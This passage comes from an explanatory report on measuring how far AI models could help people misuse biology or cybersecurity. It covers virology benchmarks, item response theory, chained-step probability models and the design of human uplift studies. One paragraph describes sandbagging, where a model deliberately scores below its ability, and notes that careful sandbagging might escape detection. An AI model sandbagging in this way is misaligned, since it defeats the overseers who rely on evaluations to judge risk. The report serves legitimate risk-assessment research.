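These rates change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. An assessor also cannot apply these rates to everyday use, where many models can search.

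### What search changes

A model that can retrieve information needs less stored knowledge. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's technical report, reports that a smaller model with search substantially outscored a larger one without it on short factual questions. If a project depends on one obscure but published fact, how often that fact appeared in the training data may hardly matter.

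The model still has to find the right source, though, and the same report observes that knowledge of the field helps it write good queries. Jackson and colleagues give the example of acronyms, which a model has to understand before it can search efficiently. Many search tools match a query to documents by a learned measure of similarity, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that these tools also systematically miss some rare subjects, even when the model relies on them to fill gaps in its own knowledge of those subjects.

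Systems sometimes do poorly on rare subjects because their sources contain little about them. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about pictures using Wikipedia and a related database. One scored 70.1 on popular subjects and 44.9 on rare ones. The researchers blamed thin or missing coverage of the rare subjects, so they added about 140 million passages and lookups in another database. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, with the system scoring 52.7 on rare subjects and 71.4 on popular ones.

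A model may also find a source but use it incorrectly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models in multi-turn conversations, each starting from one of 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge fetched the sources and checked whether they supported the claims. Even the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%, and models often cited sources that did not support their claims. Newer models probably do better, but a citation is not enough to show that a specialist answer is right.

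### Knowing facts and doing the work

Recall and reasoning are different abilities, and an overall score can hide a gap between them. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 very hard questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half.

A long task also requires procedural skill, because the model must gather information, choose what to do next and notice when something is wrong. In *DLawBench* (2026), a harmless example from legal work, models interviewed a client over several turns and then wrote up the case. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.562 on the "Resolution" measure, and the researchers concluded that legal knowledge and fluent memos were not enough to reconstruct the facts. Models also tended to accept the client's mistaken account and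 build professional-sounding advice on it. These failures had little to do with how rare the law was, but they could matter a great deal to a novice, whose account of a problem is the most likely to be mistaken.

A correct result may also rest on faulty steps. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) followed 18 legal agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps, and recorded where each error occurred. Some agents reached the right answer for the wrong reasons, which a test that marked only final answers would have missed. The errors clustered in patterns that differed with the task type, the area of law and the software framework around the model. Two products built on the same model, and therefore on the same training data, could have different weaknesses.

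### Using rarity as a lead

Rarity is good for deciding what to test first. But an assessor can't conclude that a model is weak on a topic with few papers or web pages until someone has tested it as people will use it, with the same search tools and reasoning settings. Reasoning settings can matter as much as the choice of model. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum.

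The test should also repeat each question, reverse its direction, and vary the names in it, since a model that answers wrong once may have failed to recall something it knows. If the concern is whether a model can perform a task, the test has to include that task. A model that can't recall a reference may find it in seconds with a search engine but still misapply it.

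## Mapping what a model can do within a field

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which the same model helped people with one task and hindered them with another. The researchers randomly decided which of 758 consultants could use GPT-4, then one of the best models available. On 18 tasks about launching a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the work, worked 25% faster and produced answers that graders rated more than 40% better. The researchers gave other consultants a problem based on a spreadsheet and interview notes, chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of those without AI solved it, compared with 60–70% of those with GPT-4.

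The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The frontier has moved a long way since GPT-4, but an average score over all 19 tasks would have looked excellent and hidden the problem with the last one. Assessors therefore need a competence profile, which records how well a model does on each kind of task in a field.

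### Dividing up a field

A simple profile might have five parts: facts, interpretation, troubleshooting, design and tool use. In bicycle repair, facts include the standard sizes of a part. Interpretation means working out from a photograph why a chain has worn unevenly, and troubleshooting means deciding what to do when the gears still slip after an adjustment. Design could mean planning a bicycle for a rider with one arm, and tool use could mean running the software that calculates spoke lengths. A model might do well on facts and badly on tool use, or the reverse.

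Developers already divide their tests in roughly this way. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has separate entries for laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, risk-related knowledge and several kinds of biological prediction.

Scores on different tests can't be compared directly, since one test may be harder. Testers account for this by giving the same questions to people of known skill. On a test of mostly theoretical knowledge relevant to weapons, OpenAI's o1 model scored about 87% and human experts 60%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. On a test of practical virology, OpenAI's later o3 model scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average of 22.1%.

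### The Virology Capabilities Test

The practical test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which the research nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. Each question describes a laboratory situation, and the test-taker has to say what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. After reviewing and editing the questions and trying them on non-experts, the team kept 322, of which 221 include an image.

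The questions were meant to test knowledge that competent laboratory work requires but that is "difficult to find through web searches", according to TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous abilities. The experts' scores suggest that they do. The virologists averaged 22.1% even though they had internet access and answered only questions in their own sub-areas.

Matching questions to specialties also makes the comparison with models fairer. A virologist who has spent ten years on one technique would score poorly on a test of all virology, and a model with broad knowledge would beat her too easily. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* therefore compares o3 with each expert only on questions in that expert's specialty, and reports that o3 outscored 94% of the experts, the result mentioned in the first section.

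Models have improved since. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already passed them all. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2, 2026) gives the newest result, about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about three points above GPT-6 Astra and level with Claude Opus 5.5. Once a model has outscored every expert, further improvement shows in its score but not in its rank among them.

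These results are evidence that models can do well on specialist topics. Practical virology is a small field, much of its know-how is tacit, and the questions were chosen to be hard to look up. Anyone judging only by how often the topic appears in training data would have expected models to do badly. They may do well partly because neighbouring fields are well documented. SecureBio found a similar result on a test of very rare knowledge across biology, where GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. Only one expert did better, and that person had answered just two questions in their own area.

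A model that outscores experts can still be far from reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on about 39% of the virology questions it answered. Newer models also don't improve in every area. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than earlier models on SecureBio's two virology tests and its human pathogen test, but lower on the molecular biology methods and rare-knowledge tests.

### Which questions still tell models apart

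A test is saturated when models all get nearly everything right, which makes it no longer useful for comparing them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 widely used benchmarks, and nearly half showed signs of saturation, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). A saturated test can still help in assessing misuse risk, because if its questions were good, the results mean that models can now do the task.

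Item response theory, a method from educational testing, shows which questions still carry information. It estimates the chance that a particular model answers a particular question correctly:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. This is the same logistic curve that Smith and colleagues used for references. Researchers collect the right and wrong answers of many models and find the values of θ, a and b that fit them best, so nobody has to decide beforehand which questions are hard.

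Suppose an older model with an ability of 1 and a newer one with an ability of 2 both take a test on bicycle repair. These numbers are invented.

| Question | Older model (θ = 1) | Newer model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −2, a = 1.5) | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Hard (b = 1.5, a = 1.5) | 32% | 68% |
| Badly worded (b = 1.5, a = 0.2) | 48% | 52% |
| Far too hard (b = 5, a = 1.5) | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Only the hard question separates the two models well. They score nearly the same on the easy question and the impossible one, and the badly worded one is close to a coin toss for both. On a test with 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, the older model should score about 92% and the newer one about 97%. An assessor who looked only at the totals would see a small improvement, although the newer model is more than twice as likely to get a hard question right.

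Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this method to tests of biology that could serve either medicine or weapons in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, which RAND published in August. To learn what AI can do now that it could not do before, they combined item response theory with a scheme for interpreting the tasks. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but a group of them still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk.

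Average scores on these benchmarks probably understate recent progress, for the reason the bicycle example shows. An assessor should therefore look at the hard tasks separately and be wary of claims that a new model is "similar to its predecessor" when they are based on close total scores. The connection to real-world risk is weaker, since the tasks are relevant only in theory.

The basic formula of item response theory gives each model a single ability, but a profile is useful because models have several. A model that is superb on facts and poor at design would get a middling θ that describes neither. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a related approach to join many benchmarks into one scale, which is useful for following overall progress but hides unevenness in the same way. To show the unevenness, evaluators can fit the formula separately for each kind of task or use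 a version with several abilities. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied how safely 192 models behave and needed three traits to explain most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context.

The same study found that about ten well-chosen questions could stand in for several of the full benchmarks, at 1–3% of the cost. The method could also detect simple cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can, because the formula makes it very unlikely that a model would fail easy questions but pass hard ones. More careful sandbagging might not leave such a pattern.

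When a test is fully saturated, its scores may no longer give the formula any usable information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tried to recover the lost information from transcripts of what models wrote and did during the test. Which parts of the transcripts mattered depended on the field. Hiding the models' tool use made the estimates about four times less accurate in cybersecurity but hardly affected them in coding. The method also failed on the first reasoning models of early 2025, which AI judges from late 2024 could not reliably rate.

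### Using biological software

Knowledge tests don't show whether a model can work with specialist software. In another RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in seven models from early 2026. The models had web search and had to choose a suitable program, either from a list of 53 or by naming one themselves. Some questions described only a function, while others described a whole project and left the model to work out which function the project needed.

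Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the plain questions in multiple-choice form. On the project questions, many scores were between about 30% and 70%. Part of the drop is due to refusals, because several models often declined to answer the project questions, which involved some risk. But models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse. The researchers acknowledge that the project questions may simply have been harder, since the two sets contained different questions.

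They also asked models to run two programs, with ten attempts at each version of each task. Success varied with the model and the task. Many models succeeded often, but few succeeded every time, and two of the strongest refused or were blocked in many attempts. Giving the models more background information did not reliably raise their success rates, and in one task it seemed to lower them. The researchers scored only whether the models operated the software properly and did not test whether anything it produced would work.

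Together with the knowledge tests, these results make a rough profile for biology.

| Kind of task | Model tested | Result | People on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | o1 | about 87% | experts 60% |
| Practical virology | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% | experts about 22% |
| Very rare knowledge | GPT-5.5 | 53% | all but one expert lower |
| Choosing software for a stated function | seven models from early 2026 | six above 80% | no figure |
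| Choosing software for a described project | the same seven | many between 30% and 70% | no figure |
| Open-ended ideas about threats | GPT-6.2 Astra | weak | no figure; two experts judged the answers |

The last row comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Two pandemic specialists used open-ended prompts to try to elicit novel threats from a version without safeguards, and found that it struggled to combine known ideas creatively. A proper profile would test one model on every row. This one mixes models from different years, so it can't show that GPT-6.2 Astra has the same gaps as the models in the software study.

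### Biology, chemistry, nuclear matters and cybersecurity

Biology has the most public evidence of the four fields, but much is still missing. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the benchmarks with clear public descriptions all saturated quickly, and developers reveal little about the quality of most of their other tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models, chosen because they were among the most detailed, and found gaps in all of them. Some secrecy is reasonable. OpenAI withheld the specific findings of its two pandemic experts because publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas, though this means outsiders have to take the verdict on trust.

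Chemistry usually shares a heading with biology and gets much less space. The GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", and judging by their titles, all eight concern biology or general laboratory work. A reader who sees a high score under a joint heading may wrongly take it as evidence about chemical weapons.

Even less has been published on models' nuclear abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological and chemical ability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none on nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so a thorough test would need government experts, and its results might be secret too. The planning study by Gupta and colleagues is unusual in covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lack of public results does not mean that models are weak in this field, or that nobody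 has tested them.

Cybersecurity is the easiest of the four fields to test by having a model do the work, because the work happens on a computer and another program can often check whether it succeeded. In biology, by contrast, a computer can't check whether a plan would work at a laboratory bench. Scores in cybersecurity are also extremely high. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. So the problem in cybersecurity is more that the tests are too easy than that there are too few.

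An assessor can't use public scores to rank the four fields by danger. The scores of 61% in virology and 100% in cybersecurity come from different tests, and there are almost no public scores for nuclear weapons.

### How a profile can mislead

Splitting a test into kinds of task leaves fewer questions for each, which makes each score less precise. If a model gets 14 of 21 questions right, its score is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 83%. With the same score on 322 questions, the interval runs from about 61% to 72%. SecureBio reported a margin of only 0.3 points for GPT-5.5's virology score, but a margin that narrow can only describe how much the score varied when the model took the same questions repeatedly. A different set of 322 questions could easily have changed the score by several points.

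Guessing inflates scores on multiple-choice tests. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 55%. The basic item response formula ignores this because it lets the chance of a right answer fall to zero, though a common extension adds a minimum for guessing. Guessing helps much less when a question requires marking every true statement and no false one. With five statements, a random guess succeeds one time in 32. A model may also use clues in the wording, such as by choosing the longest answer, as described earlier. SecureBio wrote a second version of its virology test that is more resistant to such shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both, so shortcuts probably explain little of its result.

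Leaked questions are harder to rule out, and they look easier than they are. Keeping questions private, as Lee and colleagues did with their software questions, helps. Turner describes an exploratory test in which OpenAI went further and had a model predict the outcomes of 21 real biology experiments whose results seven academics had not yet made public. No model could have memorized those results, but 21 questions is a very small sample.

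Refusals can make a model's score too low or too high. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. It scores 30% if testers count refusals as wrong answers and 75% if they leave them out. Had it answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 90%. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its main scores, which is sensible for measuring ability but produces some odd comparisons. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the human pathogen test after refusing more than 90% of the questions, and the ones it answered may have been easier or more harmless.

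A model's willingness to answer also changes after release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which tracks models' responses to the same biology prompts over time, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57% in early November 2026. A test that counted refusals as errors could have recorded this as a jump in biological knowledge.

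Even a single row of a profile is an average, and it depends on how many questions of each sort the testers wrote. Suppose a bicycle troubleshooting test has 80 questions on gears and 20 on wheels. A model that gets 90% of the gear questions and 20% of the wheel questions scores 76%, which beats a model that gets 70% of both, but the second model would be far more useful to someone with a broken wheel. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes publishing, next to the average, a measure called Harmony, which is higher when a model does about equally well across the parts of a test. Low Harmony can reveal that a model's performance is uneven, but an assessor still has to find out which parts the model is weak on and whether the project in question depends on them.

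## Combining strong and weak steps into a chance of success

A competence profile lists separate scores, but most serious projects need several abilities. To estimate a whole project's chance of success, an assessor also has to know which steps the project requires and how failure at one affects the others. Suppose an abstract project has five steps. With a model's help, a person has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 10% chance of completing the fifth. These numbers are invented, as are the others below that have no source.

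### The product rule

If every step is required, the chance of end-to-end success is the product of the chances of the steps:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.066

The person completes the project about one time in 15, although the average chance of success per step is 74%. If every step had a 74% chance, the project would succeed 22% of the time, so the unevenness alone makes success about three times less likely.

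| Change to the model's help | Average step | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 6.6% |
| Perfect on the four strong steps | 82% | 10% |
| Weak step rises to 50% | 82% | 33% |
| Weak step rises to 90% | 90% | 59% |

The second and third rows have the same average, but the project is more than three times as likely to succeed in the third. A new model could therefore score much better on benchmarks but provide almost no extra help with the project, or score slightly better and multiply the chance of success. The result depends on whether the model improves at the weak step.

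Economists call this pattern the O-ring model. Michael Kremer proposed it in 1993 and named it after the small part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends the model to workers who each perform two tasks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and Immorlica model ordinary work as a chain of dependent steps and find that the benefit of AI need not rise steadily as its quality improves. The benefit depends on both how many steps AI does well and whether those steps are adjacent.

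### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives too low a chance of finishing if the rates come from separate tests and the same people tend to pass all of them. Suppose half of the people attempting a project are skilled, with a 90% chance at each of five steps, and the other half are unskilled, with a 10% chance. Testing each step on a fresh group would give a success rate of 50% every time, and multiplying the five rates gives 3%. But nearly 30% of people would finish, because 59% of the skilled half would get through all five steps.

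Multiplying the chances works again if each one is the chance of passing a step among people who have passed all the earlier ones. In the example, that chance is 50% at the first step but 82% at the second, because most of the people who get that far are skilled. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the product is exact with these conditional chances, and they also recommend separate estimates for each level of skill.

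Active Site's laboratory trial shows a hint of this effect. Multiplying the success rates for its three core tasks gives about 2% with AI and 1% without, while 5% of participants with AI and 7% of those without completed all three. But only a handful of people in each group did, and chance could explain much of the difference.

Because the project requires every step, its chance of success can't exceed the chance of completing the weakest one, however strongly the steps are correlated. In the original example, that limit is 10%. Correlation matters most when several steps are of middling difficulty.

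### Ways around a weak step

A step may also be unnecessary. Someone who can't straighten a bicycle wheel can buy a new one, so the model's poor advice on wheels doesn't affect the repair. If someone can avoid the weak step of the five-step project, the chance of success rises from 6.6% to 66%.

More often, there are several ways to do a step, each with its own chance of working. If a person can try them all and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

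1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

If the routes have success rates of 10%, 30% and 30%, the chance that at least one works is 56%, and the whole project succeeds 37% of the time. An assessor who knew only about the first route would have estimated 6.6%. Anterola and colleagues warn that chain models underestimate risk in this way when they treat a step with several routes as a single obstacle. But the routes may not be independent, because a clumsy person may fail at all three for the same reason. Sometimes choosing one route also rules out the others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats this case separately. In the example, choosing the best route would then give the step a 30% chance of success and the project a 20% chance.

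The estimated chance of success also depends on how finely an analyst divides a project. Five steps at 90% each give 59%, but 20 steps at 90% each give 12%. Splitting a step should not change its overall chance, because each part should be easier than the whole. But people may give the same 90% for each part, and the project then looks harder only because the list is longer. Murray and colleagues add that fine divisions require the analyst to specify particular paths and so miss others that an expert judging the step as a whole might have allowed for. They leave out steps that are helpful but not essential.

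### Trying again

A person who fails at a step can often repeat it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The five-step project would then succeed 43% of the time instead of 6.6%.

Programmers use the same idea to test AI-written code. Their usual measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that the formula assumes each attempt is an independent draw from the model. The formula also assumes that something, usually an automatic test, can identify the attempt that worked.

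Independent draws from a model are not independent chances at a problem, though, because some questions are harder for it than others. Suppose a model can answer 20% of the questions of some kind, gets those right half the time, and never gets the others right. It still answers 10% correctly on average. But ten attempts at one question now succeed only 20% of the time, because for most questions no number of attempts is enough. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats repeated attempts at one problem as a cluster and calculates how many independent attempts they are worth:

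effective attempts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attempts and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for attempts that always succeed or fail together. In this example ρ is 0.44, so ten attempts are equivalent to about two independent ones. Two independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would produce at least one success 19% of the time, which is close to the true figure of 20%.

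Real correlations can be higher still. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. On the larger sets of questions, errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, so asking again mostly produced the same mistake. Errors from different models had a correlation of about 0.6. Larger models may behave differently, and numerical errors are not the same as failed steps. Asking again is more likely to fix a recall failure than a storage failure.

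Asking a different model to check the answer helps less than it would if models made mistakes independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. As models improve, they may therefore have more of their remaining mistakes in common.

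Retries also require the person to notice that a step has failed. Someone who doesn't notice will carry on with a project that can no longer work. Suppose a person can make up to ten independent attempts at a step, each with a 10% chance of success. If they notice every failure, they pass the step 65% of the time. If they notice 90% of failures, this falls to 46%, and if they notice half, it falls to 18%. This is why a plan that reads like expert work but contains an error that would make it fail is dangerous to its user.

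Finally, the person has to keep trying. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how long would-be attackers would persist, using past plots, surveys, and data on diets and gym membership. Of those who put in one month, he expected about 32% to last three months and 8% to last a year, with a range of 2% to 30% for the one-year figure. If he is roughly right, a calculation that assumes everyone makes ten attempts will overstate what most people achieve.

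### What the user adds

The chances so far have been for a person and a model working together. How much the model adds depends on what the person could do alone. Suppose the model again gives a 90% chance of success on each of steps one to four and 10% on step five, and that people use the model only on steps where it is better than they are.

| User | Alone | With the model | Change in percentage points | Ratio |
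|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (30% on steps one to four, 10% on step five) | 0.08% | 6.6% | +6.5 | 81 |
| Expert with one gap (20% on step one, 90% on the rest) | 13% | 59% | +46 | 4.5 |
| Expert with no gap (90% on every step) | 59% | 59% | 0 | 1 |

The expert with one gap gains about seven times as many percentage points as the novice, because the model helps with the one step she can't do and she can already do the step that the model can't. The novice gets good help with four steps but fails at the fifth. The expert with no gap gains nothing because she didn't need help, so the novice gains more than she does. Who gains more depends on whether the model's strengths match the user's weaknesses.

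The table's figures for the novice are also generous, because they hold only if he knows when to trust the model and gets everything useful out of it. A novice who leaves out important details when asking might raise his chance on each of the first four steps only to 60%, and he would then finish 1.3% of the time.

Being able to recognize a right answer can raise the chance of success. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A lawyer who could pick out the right answer whenever a model gave it would approach 98.4%, while someone who could only count votes would do better to use the best single model, if they knew which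 one it was.

### Ratios and percentage points

In the table, the novice has by far the larger ratio, but the expert with one gap gains far more percentage points. Reporting only one of these measures would be misleading. A fivefold uplift can mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%. Among 1,000 people attempting the project, the first rise means 40 extra successes and the second means 600.

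Anterola and colleagues describe a possible trigger for safeguards based on a ratio, such as a doubling of the estimated chance of success. They would require the gain to come from the hardest stages, which is sensible given the product rule. However, an increase from one in a million to two in a million would meet this trigger just as an increase from 20% to 40% would, so any such trigger should also account for the starting level.

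The size of each group also matters. In one of his scenarios, Righetti assumes that a future AI model raises the share of biology PhDs who could do the relevant laboratory work from 20% to 40%, and the share of science and engineering graduates from 1% to 11%. He estimates that about 150,000 such PhDs and 20 million such graduates have enough money to try. The graduates gain fewer percentage points, but they would add about 2 million capable people, compared with 30,000 PhDs. Almost none of these people would ever want to do harm.

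### Risk-chain models of biological misuse

Researchers had applied the product rule to biological attacks before capable language models existed. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the many people with few resources or the few powerful groups posed the greater risk. In their model, an attacker must complete several independent steps, and the chance of completing each one rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power is distributed according to a power law, so weak attackers far outnumber strong ones.

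Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack did occur, a powerful attacker would probably be responsible, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. Removing a few steps can reverse this. Suppose there are 100 weak attackers, each with a 30% chance of completing each step, and one strong attacker with a 90% chance. For a five-step project, the expected number of successes is 0.24 for the weak attackers combined and 0.59 for the strong one. For a three-step project, it is 2.7 and 0.73. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest step is the main limit on success.

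*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses Sandberg and Nelson's chain to argue that European law should treat a protein-design model as a systemic risk. It says the model could make four of the seven steps easier, which would effectively shorten the chain. But by their other result, easing four steps may achieve little if the hardest of the remaining three is unchanged. An assessment therefore needs some estimate of how hard each step is, as well as a count of the steps the model makes easier.

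Later models add more than the chance of success. Murray and colleagues, at the research organization SaferAI, multiply how often people attempt an attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much harm a success causes. They estimate each quantity without AI and then with it. Because the estimates are uncertain, a computer draws values from each range thousands of times and records the spread of results, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. AI can thus raise the risk by encouraging more attempts, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. (Unsuccessful attempts can also cause harm, which a model that counts only successes will miss.)

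Righetti's model, published by the research organization GovAI, covers epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. He puts the yearly chance of one at 0.15% without the AI help he describes and 1.0% with it, if nobody adds safeguards. His 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work and gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

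### How far to trust the inputs

The strongest reason to doubt these models is that many of their numbers are expert guesses. Guesses about cyberattacks can be checked against incident records and realistic tests. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the frequency, chance of success and harm cannot be observed in practice, because sophisticated modern attacks have essentially not happened. Careful questioning can make the experts' estimates more consistent, but there is no record of attacks to check them against. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to propose a numerical threshold for biology.

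Multiplying estimates increases the uncertainty. If each of five estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of 32. Independent errors would partly cancel, typically leaving the product off by a factor of about five, but experts who read the same papers and remember the same scares may all err in the same direction. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that a recent, prominent failure can lead experts to overestimate similar risks. Righetti's reviewers saw his estimates before giving their own, a problem he acknowledges, so their agreement with him is weaker support than it looks. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap.

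The panels are also small. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion to Murray and colleagues' paper, had nine experts estimate uplift and a single expert review each baseline. Murray and colleagues did test one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can catch large errors in cybersecurity, where he has experience to draw on.

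Some critics doubt that the detailed modelling is worth the effort. In a discussion of SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one commenter guessed that asking experts directly about the final outcome would work better. SaferAI conceded that relying on two cybersecurity benchmarks was probably its main limitation, and that experts had found some benchmark tasks irrelevant to the steps they were supposed to inform. Righetti asked his reviewers to estimate both the model's inputs and the final outcome. Several adjusted the model's answer in their overall judgement, but their estimates were broadly similar to it. This is only mild evidence for the model, because the reviewers had seen its answer first.

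Breaking the estimate into parts at least shows which guesses matter. In the five-step example, an error of ten percentage points on a strong step changes the result by about a ninth, but the same error on the weak step could double it or reduce it to zero. An assessor who can fund only one experiment should probably test the weak step. Comparisons of risk with and without AI help are also easier to defend than absolute levels, because any factor that AI leaves unchanged cancels out of the ratio. Righetti's estimates imply that the AI help he describes would raise the yearly risk about sevenfold, and his reviewers' medians imply about sixfold. But converting these ratios into a number of attacks requires a baseline, which is itself a guess.

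## Testing people on planning and computer tasks

Human uplift studies compare people who have an AI model with people who do not. They can replace some of the guesswork in estimating how much a model helps with each step of a project. The cheapest are done entirely on a computer. Participants answer specialist questions, write plans, analyse data or try to break into practice systems while researchers log what they do. These studies can't show whether someone could carry out a laboratory plan by hand, but in cybersecurity the test tasks are close to the real ones.

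### Setting up a fair comparison

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

Researchers can't recruit the attackers they worry about most, so they test students, professionals or specialists, whose motives are different. Cost limits the choice further, and one interviewee tested law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. People also disagree about whom to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices and will come sooner. But there are far more novices, and either group can gain more, depending on which steps the model does well.

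Participants' skill with AI also affects the result. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used such a tool, and perhaps much more for the same person after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand, give everyone the same training, or balance the groups by skill. They also need to say whether they are studying how well people use a model today or how well people will use it in a few years. Another interviewee complained that studies often fail to distinguish the two.

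As ordinary tools include more AI, the baseline for measuring uplift rises. Successive studies may therefore show less and less uplift even if people's total ability keeps rising. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Anthropic avoids it by measuring uplift against the tools of 2023. That comparison shows how much AI as a whole has increased what people can do, but it no longer shows what one new model adds to those already public.

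Keeping the no-AI group away from chatbots is harder than keeping the control group in a medical trial away from the drug. Paskov and colleagues list possible measures, including blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops, and offering an amnesty afterwards so that participants can admit to using a chatbot without losing their pay. Several of the people they interviewed preferred good incentives to surveillance.

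A study's time limit can create or hide uplift. Suppose a model drafts a plan in one hour that would take an unaided person a day. A one-hour study would find a large effect, while a one-week study might find none. The right limit depends on the threat being assessed. An attacker who has months gains little from saving a day, unless he would otherwise have given up.

The model may change during a study. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, although its name had stayed the same. If some participants use the model before such a change and others after it, the results combine data from two different versions. Researchers also have to choose between the public version, which shows what ordinary users would get, and a version without safeguards, which comes closer to showing the most the model could contribute.

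Finally, participants know whether they have an AI model, since no dummy version exists. People who expect the model to help may try harder or keep going longer. Graders can still score answers without knowing which group wrote them.

### The planning studies of early 2024

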